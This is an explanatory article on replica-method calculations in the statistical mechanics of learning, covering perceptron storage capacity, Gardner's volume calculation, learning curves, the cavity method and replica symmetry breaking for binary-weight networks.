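# Replica calculations of storage capacity and learning curves in perceptrons and two-layer neural networks

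## Perceptrons, storage capacity and learning curves

The statistical mechanics of learning is a branch of theoretical physics that treats the adjustable weights of a neural network like the atoms of a disordered magnet, as a very large number of interacting variables whose collective behaviour can be described by a few averages. Two of its oldest questions concern networks that sort inputs into two classes: how many arbitrary examples such a network can memorise (its storage capacity), and how fast its error on new inputs falls as it trains on more examples (its learning curve). Physicists have mostly computed both with the replica method, which they developed for spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths.

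Elizabeth Gardner (1957–1988), a British theoretical physicist, worked on spin glasses at Saclay and Edinburgh before she turned to neural networks. She published her calculations of storage capacity in 1987 and 1988, and died in June 1988, aged thirty.

### The networks

A perceptron multiplies each of the N numbers in its input x by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the total, sgn(w·x), which is +1 or −1. The inputs for which w·x = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to the weight vector w, and the output is +1 on the side w points to. Doubling every weight doesn't change the output, so theorists fix the length of w, usually by setting w·w = N. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the model around 1960, also gave it a training rule. The rule goes through the examples in any order and, whenever the output is wrong, adds to the weights a small multiple of that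 input, times its correct label. If any perceptron can fit the examples, the rule finds one and stops (Kinzel 1997, *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*).

The two-layer networks studied here have K perceptrons, called hidden units, between the input and the output. Hidden unit k has its own weight vector and outputs a sign τ_k. The output unit combines the K signs by a fixed rule, so only the hidden units' weights are learned. In a committee machine the rule is a majority vote, sgn(τ₁ + … + τ_K), and in a parity machine it is the product τ₁τ₂…τ_K. With three hidden units and signs +1, +1 and −1, the committee's output is +1 and the parity machine's is −1. Reversing one hidden unit's sign always reverses a parity machine's output, but it reverses a committee's only when the vote is close.

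Committee and parity machines can each be fully connected or tree-structured. In the fully connected version, each of the K hidden units receives all N inputs, giving KN weights. In the tree version, each receives its own N/K inputs, giving N weights. The string of hidden-unit signs is usually called the internal representation, as in *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* (Mertens and Engel, 1996). A training example specifies the output but not the internal representation. With three hidden units, for example, four of the eight possible strings give an output of +1 in each machine. Much of the difficulty of two-layer networks comes from this freedom.

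### Gardner's question

In 1982 John Hopfield proposed a network as a toy model of memory. It has N neurons, each in state +1 or −1, and a coupling J_ij from every neuron j to every neuron i. At each step neuron i takes the sign of the sum of the other neurons' states, weighted by their couplings to it. The network has stored a pattern if, started in or near that pattern, it settles there. Hopfield set each coupling J_ij by Hebb's rule, which sums the product of the states of neurons i and j over all the patterns. With these couplings the network can store about 0.14N random patterns.

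Hebb's rule is only one way to choose the couplings. As Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) put it in *Neural networks*, the natural next question is how high the capacity could go over all possible choices. Gardner answered this question, and her answer does not depend on any particular learning algorithm, as Mézard (1989) stressed in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, a tribute written after her death.

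Choosing the network's roughly N² couplings splits into N separate perceptron problems, as long as nothing forces J_ij to equal J_ji. A pattern ξ is stable if ξ_i = sgn(Σ_j J_ij ξ_j) for every neuron i, and the condition for neuron i involves only the couplings that lead into it. In the perceptron problem for neuron i, the inputs are the states of the other neurons and the label is the state neuron i should take. Random patterns give random labels, so the best possible memory stores as many patterns as one perceptron can fit with randomly labelled inputs. For large N that number is 2N, about fourteen times what Hebb's rule achieves. Kinzel points out that the optimal couplings are not symmetric, so the equilibrium physics used to solve Hopfield's network no longer applies to the resulting memory.

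The capacity of 2N applies to patterns in which +1 and −1 are equally common. Gardner (1987) also treated biased patterns and found that the optimal capacity rises as they become more correlated.

Fitting random labels is called the storage problem. Its natural variable is the load α, the number of examples P divided by the number of adjustable weights. The storage capacity α_c is the load above which a large network can almost never fit the labels without error.

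### Counting the separable labellings

The perceptron's capacity follows from a count, much older than the replica method, of the ways a perceptron can label a set of points. Kinzel credits this count to the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, in 1852, and Thomas Cover derived it again in the 1960s for pattern recognition. Suppose P points in N dimensions are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. There are 2^P ways to label them +1 or −1, and C(P, N) is the number of those labellings that some perceptron can produce.

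Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, gives the argument in a few lines. Add one more point. Every labelling of the old points that a perceptron could produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some hyperplane that produces the old labelling passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side without disturbing the rest. A hyperplane forced through a given point has one dimension less to move in, so the number of such labellings is C(P, N−1). Hence

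C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

A single point can take two labels in any dimension, so C(1, N) = 2. In one dimension the only choice is the sign of the single weight, so C(P, 1) = 2. Pascal's triangle obeys the same rule of addition, and the solution is

C(P, N) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} binom(P−1, i),

where binom(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n.

For P = 10 points in N = 5 dimensions, the terms of the sum are 1, 9, 36, 84 and 126. They add up to 256, and doubling gives 512, exactly half of the 1,024 possible labellings. The recursion gives the same number, since nine points allow 326 labellings in five dimensions and 186 in four, and these add up to 512. The result is exactly half because the formula adds the first five of the ten entries in a symmetric row of Pascal's triangle. The same holds whenever P = 2N, which is why *Counting the learnable functions of structured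 data* (2019) uses the half-way point to define capacity for networks of finite size.

The fraction C(P, N)/2^P falls more abruptly around P = 2N as N grows. It equals the probability that P−1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N−1 heads. The expected number of heads is close to P/2, and the actual number typically varies by about √P/2. At a fixed load α = P/N, the distance between the expected number and the cutoff is about N(1 − α/2), which grows in proportion to N, while the spread grows only as √N. In a large network the spread is therefore small compared with the distance, and the fraction becomes a step function, equal to 1 below P = 2N and 0 above it.

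| Input dimension N | Share separable at P = 1.6N | At P = 2N | At P = 2.4N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 50% | 27% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 3% |
| 500 | all but less than one in a trillion | 50% | a few in a billion |

Kinzel gives an example well below the step, with 250 randomly coloured points in 200 dimensions. The share of colourings that no hyperplane can separate is about 4 × 10⁻²³, and Rosenblatt's rule found a separating hyperplane for the colouring Kinzel tried. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) uses the same formula to show what happens when randomly labelled points are added until no perceptron fits them all. In N dimensions, the expected number of points that could still be fitted is 2N, which is also the average number of fair coin tosses needed to get N heads.

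The count assumes that the points are in general position. If they lie in some special arrangement, there are fewer separable labellings, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number is then harder to find. The count also doesn't measure the volume of successful weights, and its recursion depends on having a single hyperplane to tilt. Gardner's replica calculation is longer but gives the same capacity of 2, and physicists could adapt it to cases that the counting argument does not cover.

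### Learning a rule

A network trained on random labels cannot generalise, because it labels a new input correctly half the time whatever its weights. A learning curve therefore requires labels that follow a rule. Usually a second network with fixed weights, called the teacher, provides the rule by labelling the inputs. A student network trains on these labelled examples, and its generalisation error ε is the probability that it labels a new input differently from the teacher. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, describes the storage problem as the extreme case of a noisy teacher, whose labels are completely independent of the inputs.

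The two problems also differ in what happens to the version space, the set of all weights that fit every example. With random labels, it shrinks as examples are added and becomes empty at the storage capacity. When a noiseless teacher of the student's own type provides the labels, the version space always contains the teacher's weights, so it never becomes empty. It shrinks around those weights, and the learning curve shows how quickly.

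When both networks are perceptrons, a single angle fixes the error. Let θ be the angle between the student's weight vector w and the teacher's weight vector B. Both outputs depend only on w·x and B·x, so only the part of x that lies in the plane of the two vectors matters. If the inputs favour no direction, that part points in every direction of the plane with equal probability. In the plane, the student's boundary and the teacher's boundary are two lines that cross at angle θ, and the networks disagree when x falls in either of the two opposite wedges between them. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the full 2π, so ε = θ/π. The overlap R is the normalised inner product of the two weight vectors, which is the cosine of θ, and therefore

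ε = arccos(R)/π.

A student with no overlap with the teacher is wrong half the time. The error is one third at R = 0.5, about 14% at R = 0.9, and between 4% and 5% at R = 0.99. It falls slowly near R = 1 because it shrinks only as the square root of 1 − R. The derivation is exact for Gaussian inputs. It also holds for ±1 inputs in large networks if no small group of weights dominates, because w·x and B·x are then sums of many small terms and so are approximately Gaussian.

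The formula gives the whole learning curve once R is known at each load. Two-layer networks need more than one such number, and Gabrié and colleagues describe a table of overlaps with one entry for each pairing of a student hidden unit with a teacher hidden unit.

### Typical and worst cases

A capacity of 2, or a curve for R, holds for nearly every training set drawn from one stated distribution. Computer scientists have more often looked for guarantees that hold for any distribution of inputs and any target rule. They usually measure a network's flexibility by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the network can label in every possible way. A perceptron without a threshold has d = N. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues summarise the resulting bound in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. A student that fits all m examples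 has an error of at most order d/m, up to logarithmic factors, and essentially no better bound can hold for every distribution. But the bound is uninformative when m is smaller than d, and experiments on handwritten digits had sometimes shown good generalisation with considerably fewer examples than weights.

For the perceptron with continuous weights, worst and typical cases barely differ, because every set of points in general position allows the same number of labellings. Mertens and Engel describe a perceptron where the two cases differ more, one whose weights can only be 0 or 1. If the inputs are the N vectors with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, and the threshold is one half, each output matches a different weight. All 2^N labellings are therefore available, and the VC dimension is at least N. On random inputs the storage capacity is only 0.59N. The VC dimension is larger because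 it is determined by one special set of inputs, which a random training set will not resemble.

In two-layer networks, the gap between typical-case error and worst-case bounds can be wide. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) compares a committee machine's error when it learns from a matching teacher with a worst-case bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels. For large α, here the number of examples per input dimension, the error falls as K/α, while the bound falls only as the square root of K√(log K)/α. A hundred times more data therefore cuts the error a hundredfold but the bound only tenfold. The typical-case prediction is sharper, but it holds only for the data distribution assumed in the calculation.

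Typical behaviour becomes sharply defined only in large networks. If the network size N grows while the number of examples P stays fixed, the examples soon become too few for the student to learn anything, so theorists let P and N grow together at a fixed load P/N. Haussler and colleagues remark that experimentalists often describe learning curves in similar terms, saying that there are half, twice or ten times as many examples as parameters.

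Averaging the Gardner volume, the share of all possible weight vectors that fit every example, can misrepresent a typical training set. Any given weight vector matches a random label with probability one half, so the volume averaged over training sets is exactly 2^−P at every load, where P is the number of examples. Yet above a load of 2, nearly every training set has volume zero. As Urbanczik observes, a few training sets must then have volumes much larger than 2^−P, and these produce the whole average.

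Suppose, as a toy model, that each example multiplies the volume by 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. After a hundred examples the average volume is 0.5¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, but a typical run has fifty factors of each kind and ends with a volume near 10⁻⁵². Taking the logarithm turns the product of many random factors into a sum, and such sums stay close to their mean. Urbanczik's scaling argument gives a variance of order 1/N for the logarithm of the volume divided by N, so in a large network this quantity has practically the same value for any training set. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging. They therefore average the logarithm, and the replica method is a way to calculate that otherwise very difficult average.

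In the standard model, the inputs are lists of N independent numbers, each either Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 or ±1 with equal probability. The labels are either random and independent of the inputs, or the output of a teacher network with random weights. The student's weights are either continuous with a fixed total length or binary (±1). P and N go to infinity at a fixed load, and in most of the two-layer calculations the number of hidden units stays finite. Photographs and text are not lists of independent random numbers, and how much that matters is a separate question.

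## Gardner's calculation of the perceptron's capacity

Gardner studied capacity by calculating a relative volume, the fraction of all weight vectors of length √N that fit P randomly labelled examples. Most steps of her calculation have a plain meaning. Urbanczik gives a compact version that requires only correct labels, and Zhong (2023), in *Non-Equilibrium Physics*, works through one that also requires a margin.

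### The volume and its logarithm

Let y be the label of an input x. A weight vector w fits this example with margin κ if

y w·x/√N ≥ κ.

The left-hand side is the example's stability. Because w has length √N, the stability equals the distance from x to the perceptron's boundary, with a minus sign if x is on the wrong side. For a random example and a fixed w, the stability is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With κ = 0, the condition requires only correct labels. A positive margin is useful in a Hopfield-type memory because, as Mézard notes, larger stabilities let the network recover a pattern from more badly corrupted starting states.

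The Gardner volume is

V = ∫ dw Π_μ Θ(y_μ w·x_μ/√N − κ).

The integral runs over the sphere of allowed weight vectors, whose total volume is set to 1, and the index μ runs over the P examples. The step function Θ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones, so the product is 1 if w fits every example and 0 otherwise.

A fixed w fits each random example with probability H(κ), where H(u) = ∫_u^∞ Dt is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u, and Dt = e^(−t²/2) dt/√(2π) is the standard Gaussian measure. The average of V over training sets is therefore ⟨V⟩ = H(κ)^P. At zero margin this equals 2^(−P), which does not indicate the capacity. Jensen's inequality gives ⟨ln V⟩ ≤ ln⟨V⟩, and Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that the calculation of ⟨V⟩ is still useful as an upper bound. Finding the capacity requires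 the quenched average, ⟨ln V⟩/N.

### The replica trick

Averaging ln V directly is hard because all the random examples sit inside an integral, which sits inside a logarithm. Powers of V are easier. When n is close to zero, Vⁿ = e^(n ln V) is close to 1 + n ln V, and therefore

⟨ln V⟩ = lim_{n→0} (⟨Vⁿ⟩ − 1)/n.

For example, if V = 0.01, then ln V = −4.605, and (Vⁿ − 1)/n with n = 0.001 is −4.595. The identity is exact. The trick physicists use is to calculate ⟨Vⁿ⟩ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, find a formula that contains n as an ordinary variable, and then let n go to zero in that formula. In lecture slides on the method, Coolen traces the idea to Marc Kac in 1968 and its first use in physics to David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick's work on spin glasses in 1975.

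For a whole number n, Vⁿ is a product of n identical integrals, or equivalently one integral over n weight vectors w₁, …, w_n, called replicas. Vⁿ is the probability that n randomly chosen weight vectors all fit the same training set.

### Averaging over the examples

The next step reverses the order of the two averages, taking the one over the training set first while the n weight vectors stay fixed. Because the examples are independent, this average is the probability that all n vectors fit one random example, raised to the power P.

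On a single random example, each of the n weight vectors has a stability. With Gaussian inputs, these stabilities are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of stabilities a and b is the overlap q_ab = w_a·w_b/N. The probability that all n exceed κ therefore depends on the weight vectors only through their overlaps. Lucibello and Malatesta note that for large N, only the first two moments of the input distribution matter as long as the components are independent, so ±1 inputs give the same result.

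The replicas are independent for a given training set, but averaging over training sets couples them, because similar weight vectors are more likely to both fit a random example. At zero margin, two weight vectors with overlap q both fit a random example with probability 1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π), which is one quarter if they are orthogonal, one third at q = 0.5 and one half if they are identical.

Only the overlaps matter, so the integral over nN weights can become an integral over the n × n matrix Q of overlaps, which has ones on its diagonal. This requires knowing what share of the space of weight vectors corresponds to each Q, which Urbanczik shows is proportional to (det Q)^((N−n−1)/2). For two vectors with overlap q, this factor is (1 − q²)^((N−3)/2). When N = 100, an overlap of 0.5 is about a million times less likely than an overlap of zero, and in general random directions in a high-dimensional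 space are nearly always close to orthogonal.

With P = αN, and leaving out factors that do not matter for large N, the result is

⟨Vⁿ⟩ ≈ ∫ dQ exp{N [½ ln det Q + α ln p(Q)]},

where p(Q) is the probability that n Gaussian numbers with covariance matrix Q all exceed κ. The integral now has only n(n−1)/2 variables, however large N is, and N appears in the exponent. As N grows, the region around the largest value of the bracket contributes practically everything, so (1/N) ln⟨Vⁿ⟩ tends to the maximum of the bracket over Q. This is the saddle-point method. The first term in the bracket is largest when the replicas are orthogonal and the second when they are identical, and the maximum lies in between.

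### One overlap for every pair

Maximizing over all possible matrices is difficult, so Gardner assumed replica symmetry, in which all pairs of replicas have the same overlap q. The replicas are interchangeable, so relabelling them leaves the bracket unchanged. If the maximum is unique, it must therefore have this symmetry.

Both terms now simplify. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and q everywhere else has one eigenvalue 1 + (n−1)q and n−1 eigenvalues 1 − q, and the determinant is their product. Gaussian numbers with these covariances can be built from a shared part and private parts, as √(1−q) z_a − √q t, where t is common to all replicas and each z_a belongs to one of them. (The minus sign makes no difference, since t is symmetric around zero, but it tidies the final formula.) Once t is fixed, the replicas are independent and each exceeds κ with probability H(u), where

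u = (κ + √q t)/√(1−q).

The bracket becomes

f(n, q) = ½ ln[1 + (n−1)q] + ½(n−1) ln(1−q) + α ln ∫Dt H(u)ⁿ.

In this formula n no longer has to be a whole number. At n = 0 the first two terms cancel and the third vanishes, so for small n the function is proportional to n, and its slope is

g(q) = ½[q/(1−q) + ln(1−q)] + α ∫Dt ln H(u).

One oddity remains, which is that the maximum over q has become a minimum. Urbanczik explains this by looking at n = 1, where there are no pairs of replicas and f does not depend on q at all. Close to n = 1, f is a constant plus (n−1) times some function of q. If n is slightly above 1, the largest f is at the maximum of that function. If n is slightly below 1, the factor n−1 is negative, and the same value of q gives the smallest f. For q to change continuously with n, the calculation has to follow the minimum from there down to zero. The quenched average is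 therefore

lim_{N→∞} ⟨ln V⟩/N = min_q g(q).

Physicists call the first part of g the entropy term and the second the energy term. The entropy term depends only on which weight vectors are allowed, and the energy term only on the condition each example imposes on them. This separation makes the method easy to adapt. Zhong changes the entropy term to treat perceptrons whose weights must follow a prescribed distribution. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*, keep the spherical weights and change the energy term, replacing the sign function with one that oscillates, as in a simple quantum circuit. The capacity then rises with the frequency of the oscillation and can diverge. They call the advantage "pseudo quantum" because a classical network with the same output function would gain as much.

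### What q measures

At the minimum, the integration variable q equals the typical overlap between two weight vectors picked at random from the version space of the same training set. It is also the squared length of the average solution when each solution has length 1. With no examples, every weight vector is a solution and q is zero. Benatti and colleagues describe how q then increases steadily with the load.

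At zero margin, minimising g numerically gives an overlap of 0.5 at a load of about 0.84, 0.8 at about 1.45 and 0.9 at about 1.70. The first of these cases can almost be done by hand. With κ = 0 and q = ½, u is simply t, and H(t) is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of its logarithm is exactly −1, so at α ≈ 0.84

g = ½(1 − ln 2) − 0.84 ≈ −0.69.

The plain average gives −0.84 ln 2 ≈ −0.58 instead. For N = 100, the typical volume is about e^(−69) and the average volume about e^(−58), so even at less than half the capacity, the average exceeds the typical volume by a factor of more than 30,000.

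### Capacity as the point where q reaches 1

When only one weight vector fits the examples, any two solutions coincide and q = 1. The capacity is therefore the load at which the minimum of g reaches q = 1, where both terms of g diverge.

The entropy term grows as 1/[2(1−q)]. In the energy term, the denominator of u goes to zero, so what happens depends on the sign of κ + t. For t below −κ, u goes to −∞, H(u) tends to 1, and its logarithm contributes nothing. For t above −κ, u goes to +∞, and there ln H(u) is close to −u²/2, which is −(t+κ)²/[2(1−q)]. Together,

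g(q) ≈ 1/[2(1−q)] × [1 − α ∫_{−κ}^{∞} Dt (t+κ)²].

If the bracket is positive, g rises to +∞ as q approaches 1, so its minimum is finite and lies at some smaller overlap. The typical volume is then exponentially small in N but not zero. If the bracket is negative, g falls to −∞ and the volume is zero for nearly every training set. The sign changes at

α_c(κ) = 1 / ∫_{−κ}^{∞} Dt (t+κ)².

At zero margin the integral is half the variance of a standard Gaussian, or ½, so the capacity is 2. At κ = 0.5 the integral is 1.040 and the capacity 0.96, and at κ = 1 it is 1.925 and the capacity 0.52.

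These margins are substantial. A random point lies at least 0.5 from a given boundary with probability 62%, and at least 1 from it with probability 32%. At a load of 0.5, a perceptron can place every example on its correct side and at least 1 from the boundary. The formula also gives the largest possible margin at a given load, which is about 0.47 when there are as many examples as weights.

### Why replica symmetry holds

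We have not yet justified using a single overlap q. If the solutions formed separate clusters, two solutions from the same cluster would have a larger overlap than two from different clusters, and one value of q could not describe both.

Such clusters cannot occur in the perceptron with continuous weights and a non-negative margin, because of the geometry of its solutions. Lucibello and Malatesta build up the version space one example at a time. At zero margin, each example restricts the weights to exactly half of the sphere, and an intersection of half-spheres is convex, so the shortest arc between any two solutions consists entirely of solutions. For a positive margin, Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, replaces the sphere with the solid ball it encloses. If a vector inside the ball meets every constraint, lengthening it to reach the sphere multiplies all its stabilities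 by the same factor above 1, so it still meets them. Examples can therefore be stored on the sphere exactly when they can be stored in the ball, where the set of solutions is convex. The argument fails for a negative margin, since lengthening the vector makes negative stabilities more negative. It also fails for binary weights, because the points between two solutions are not allowed weight vectors.

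Convexity alone doesn't prove that nearly all pairs of solutions have the same overlap, since a convex region can be long and thin. Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2001), in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, resolved this problem by proving Gardner's formula for the typical volume.

### Correlated patterns

For biased patterns, Gardner fixed the magnetisation m, the average of the +1 and −1 states. Two such patterns have a correlation of m². The capacity rises with this correlation, which may seem surprising, since similar patterns ought to be easier to confuse.

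The reason is that the inputs to a neuron and the state it should take are biased in the same direction. Split each input into its mean m and a fluctuation around it. The mean parts add up to m times the sum of the weights, which is the same for every pattern, so this sum works as an adjustable threshold. A suitable threshold v in favour of the commoner label makes most patterns easier to store, at the cost of making the rarer ones harder. In effect, the examples with the commoner label have a margin of −v and the others a margin of +v. Writing I(κ) for the integral in Gardner's formula, the capacity for correct labels is

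1/α_c = min_v [½(1+m) I(−v) + ½(1−m) I(v)].

Unbiased patterns need no threshold, and the formula gives a capacity of 2. The capacity rises to 2.41 at m = 0.5, where three quarters of the states are +1, and to about 6.1 at m = 0.9, where 95% are +1.

These values are consistent with Schläfli's count, which gives all 2^P labellings equal weight. Strongly biased labellings are a tiny minority of these, and the perceptron can still produce them when it can produce almost none of the others. A biased label carries less than one bit, so the information stored falls slightly even though the capacity rises. The capacity multiplied by the information per label is 2 bits per weight at m = 0, 1.95 at m = 0.5 and 1.74 at m = 0.9.

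### The cavity derivation

Mézard rederived Gardner's results without replicas, using the cavity method, which compares a large system with the same system with one element added. Mézard made this comparison twice, first adding an example and then a weight.

Suppose a new random example is added to a perceptron problem that has many solutions. Across these solutions, the example's stability follows a Gaussian distribution with mean h and variance 1 − q, where h itself varies between examples with variance q. The fraction of the version space that remains is the part of this distribution above κ, or H((κ−h)/√(1−q)). Averaging the logarithm of this fraction over h gives exactly the integral in Gardner's energy term, so the term measures how much one more example typically shrinks the volume.

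In the case above, with q = ½ and no margin, the surviving share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its mean is one half, which agrees with the average volume of 2^(−P). The mean of its logarithm is −1, so a new example typically divides the volume by e ≈ 2.7 instead of 2.

Adding a weight determines q. The new weight changes each example's stability by an amount of order 1/√N, which makes no difference to examples far from the margin. Only examples whose stability is very close to κ restrict the new weight. The first step gives the number of these examples, which determines how much the new weight varies between solutions. Since the new weight is no different from the old ones, its variation must agree with the q assumed at the start. This condition gives the same q as Gardner's minimum.

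The first step relies on the assumption that the weights are only weakly correlated across the solutions, and the second on the same assumption about the stabilities of different examples. For Mézard, these two assumptions are the physical content of replica symmetry, which looks like an abstract statement about a matrix in the replica calculation. The cavity method also yields equations for one particular training set, known as TAP equations after Thouless, Anderson and Palmer. Mézard regarded the two methods as complementary and thought the replica method was more compact and possibly more systematic.

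### Gaps in the replica argument

Even when replica symmetry is correct, two steps of the replica calculation have no justification. One is the continuation from whole numbers n to values near zero. A function's values at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on don't determine its values at other n. Adding a multiple of sin(πn), for example, changes none of those values but changes the slope at n = 0, which is the quantity Gardner needed. The other is an exchange of limits. The replica identity requires n to go to zero while N stays fixed, but the saddle-point method takes N to infinity first, with n fixed at a whole number.

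According to *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem of the McCulloch–Pitts neuron*, Gardner's recovery of the known capacity of 2 greatly raised confidence in the replica method. But this checked only the capacity at zero margin. Evidence for positive margins and for the volume below capacity came from the cavity method, and later from Shcherbina and Tirozzi's proof and from simulations.

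The average logarithm is also a problem in a network of finite size, because some sets of labels are impossible to fit once there are more examples than weights. With N = 5 and P = 6, Schläfli's formula gives 62 separable labellings out of 64. The other two have zero volume, whose logarithm is −∞, and even one such labelling, however improbable, makes the average over all training sets −∞. Urbanczik therefore points out that the finite value of ⟨ln V⟩/N from the replica calculation cannot be literally correct for loads between 1 and 2. The value does describe nearly all training sets, since the probability of an impossible one vanishes as N grows.

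A finite temperature repairs this. In 1988 Gardner and Bernard Derrida replaced the strict requirement that w fit every example by a penalty for each one it fails to fit. A weight vector with E such failures counts with weight e^(−βE), where β is the inverse temperature, and the volume V becomes

Z = ∫ dw e^(−βE(w)).

No weight vector can fail on more than P examples, so Z is at least e^(−βP) and its logarithm is always finite. The derivation is the same as before, except that H(u) in the energy term becomes H(u) + e^(−β)[1 − H(u)], because each example that w fails to fit now multiplies its contribution to Z by e^(−β) instead of by zero. Taking N to infinity and then β to infinity recovers Gardner's formula, now from an average that exists. Z also remains meaningful above capacity, where increasing β favors the weight vectors with the fewest errors, although replica symmetry no longer holds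 there.

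## Binary weights, excess load and negative margins: where replica symmetry fails

Gardner's assumption of a single overlap q can fail when the weights are binary, the margin is negative or the load is above capacity. Around 1980, Giorgio Parisi worked out how to treat such cases in spin glasses by letting the overlap matrix contain more than one value.

### Parisi's overlap matrices

One-step replica symmetry breaking (RSB), the simplest version, divides the n replicas into groups of m. Two replicas in the same group have overlap q₁, and two in different groups have a smaller overlap q₀. For example, with n = 6 and m = 3, six of the fifteen pairs have overlap q₁ and nine have overlap q₀.

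The share of pairs of replicas that lie within a group is (m−1)/(n−1). When n goes to zero, this becomes 1 − m, which is a valid share only if m lies between 0 and 1. The whole number m therefore becomes a fraction in this limit, and 1 − m is the probability that two randomly chosen solutions belong to the same cluster.

Splitting each group into smaller groups gives two-step RSB, and k rounds of splitting give k + 1 overlap values. The solutions then form clusters within clusters, like a family tree, and the overlap of two solutions depends on how far back their branches meet. Among any three solutions, the two smallest of the three overlaps are therefore equal, a property called ultrametricity.

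Parisi collected the overlap values in a function q(x), for x from 0 to 1. Its inverse x(q) is the probability that two random solutions have an overlap of at most q. With replica symmetry q(x) is constant, and with one-step RSB it jumps from q₀ to q₁ at x = m. In full RSB, the limit of infinitely many steps, q(x) rises continuously over some interval, so the clusters have subclusters at every scale.

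Breaking replica symmetry introduces more overlap values, so Gardner's minimum over q becomes a minimum over more variables. This can only lower the predicted volume, so a capacity calculated by wrongly assuming replica symmetry is too high.

### The stability test

In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless devised a test of whether a replica-symmetric solution is stable against a small disturbance. If the overlaps within each group of replicas exceed the rest by a small amount δ, the saddle-point equations give a new difference, Λδ. This difference dies out if Λ is below 1 but grows if Λ is above 1, breaking the symmetry.

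For the perceptron with continuous weights,

Λ = α(1−q)² ∫Dt [L″(√q t)]², where L(h) = ln H((κ+h)/√(1−q)).

L is the logarithm in Gardner's energy term, and its second derivative L″ measures how strongly one example responds to a change in the weights. Examples with a strong response increase Λ.

Because the test is local, it detects when the overlap starts to split continuously into two values, but not a different solution with q₁ far from q. This limitation matters for binary weights, for example.

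### Four candidate capacities for binary weights

If every weight must be +1 or −1, there are only 2^N possible weight vectors, the corners of a hypercube. Gardner and Derrida treated this case in 1988. The energy term stays the same, but the entropy term now counts corners. At zero margin, the replica-symmetric entropy, meaning the logarithm of the typical number of solutions divided by N, is the stationary value of

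s = ∫Dz ln[2 cosh(√r z)] − ½r(1−q) + α ∫Dt ln H(√q t/√(1−q)).

The auxiliary variable r describes how strongly individual weights prefer one of their two values. The average of a weight over the solutions is tanh(√r z), with a different Gaussian z for each weight. With no examples, q and r are zero and s is ln 2, because all 2^N weight vectors are solutions.

Gardner defined capacity as the load at which q reaches 1. As q approaches 1, the first two terms of s grow as 1/[π(1−q)], whereas the entropy term for continuous weights grew as 1/[2(1−q)]. The binary capacity by this criterion is therefore 2/π times the continuous one, or 4/π ≈ 1.27 at zero margin. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) reports the same factor for sparse patterns, in which few neurons are active.

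But a capacity of 1.27 is impossible, because N binary weights cannot store more than N bits. A given weight vector fits αN random labels with probability 2^(−αN), so the expected number of solutions among the 2^N possible weight vectors is 2^((1−α)N), which approaches zero as N grows when α exceeds 1.

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, set out four loads at which something happens to the calculation:

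| Load α | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | The replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero |
| 1 | The expected number of solutions falls below one |
| 1.015 | The replica-symmetric solution fails the stability test |
| 1.27 | The replica-symmetric overlap reaches 1 |

The entropy can legitimately go to minus infinity for continuous weights, because there it is the logarithm of a volume. For binary weights it is the logarithm of a whole number. A negative value means that fewer than one solution exists, so replica symmetry must be wrong above 0.83. This happens well before the stability test gives any warning. (The later review by Györgyi, in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem of the McCulloch-Pitts neuron*, puts the instability at 4/π, but Krauth and Mézard computed 1.015, and Gardner and Derrida had already noted that it comes before 4/π.)

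Krauth and Mézard also gave a geometric reason to expect a capacity near 0.83. For continuous weights, the solutions occupy a fraction f of the sphere. The binary solutions are the corners of the hypercube that lie in this region, so they should run out when f is about 2^(−N). Gardner's formula gives this value at a load of 0.85, where the typical overlap is close to 0.5. This overlap is close to the 0.56 that the binary calculation gives at zero entropy, and far from 1.

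With Gaussian inputs, the region has a random orientation relative to the hypercube, so the expected number of corners inside it is exactly 2^N f. This number is tiny when α is above 0.85, so there are almost never any solutions. Below 0.85 it is large, but a typical region may still contain no corner, because the region has structure. Krauth and Mézard pointed out that when α is below 1, some directions are perpendicular to every input, and the examples do not restrict the weights along them.

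### Why the entropy decides

To choose between the candidates, Krauth and Mézard looked for a one-step solution at a positive temperature T = 1/β, where a weight vector with E errors has the Boltzmann factor e^(−βE). They found one only at q₁ = 1, where each cluster consists of a single weight vector.

This makes the calculation surprisingly simple. All m replicas in a group now sit on the same weight vector, so together they count with weight e^(−βmE), just as one replica would at inverse temperature βm. The n replicas at inverse temperature β behave like n/m replicas at βm. If φ(β) is the replica-symmetric value of (ln Z)/N, the one-step value is therefore

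φ(βm)/m.

We now minimise this over m. The derivative with respect to m is −s(βm)/m², where s(β) = φ(β) − βφ′(β) is the replica-symmetric entropy at inverse temperature β. The minimum is where s(βm) = 0. If the entropy vanishes at temperature T_c, then m = T/T_c.

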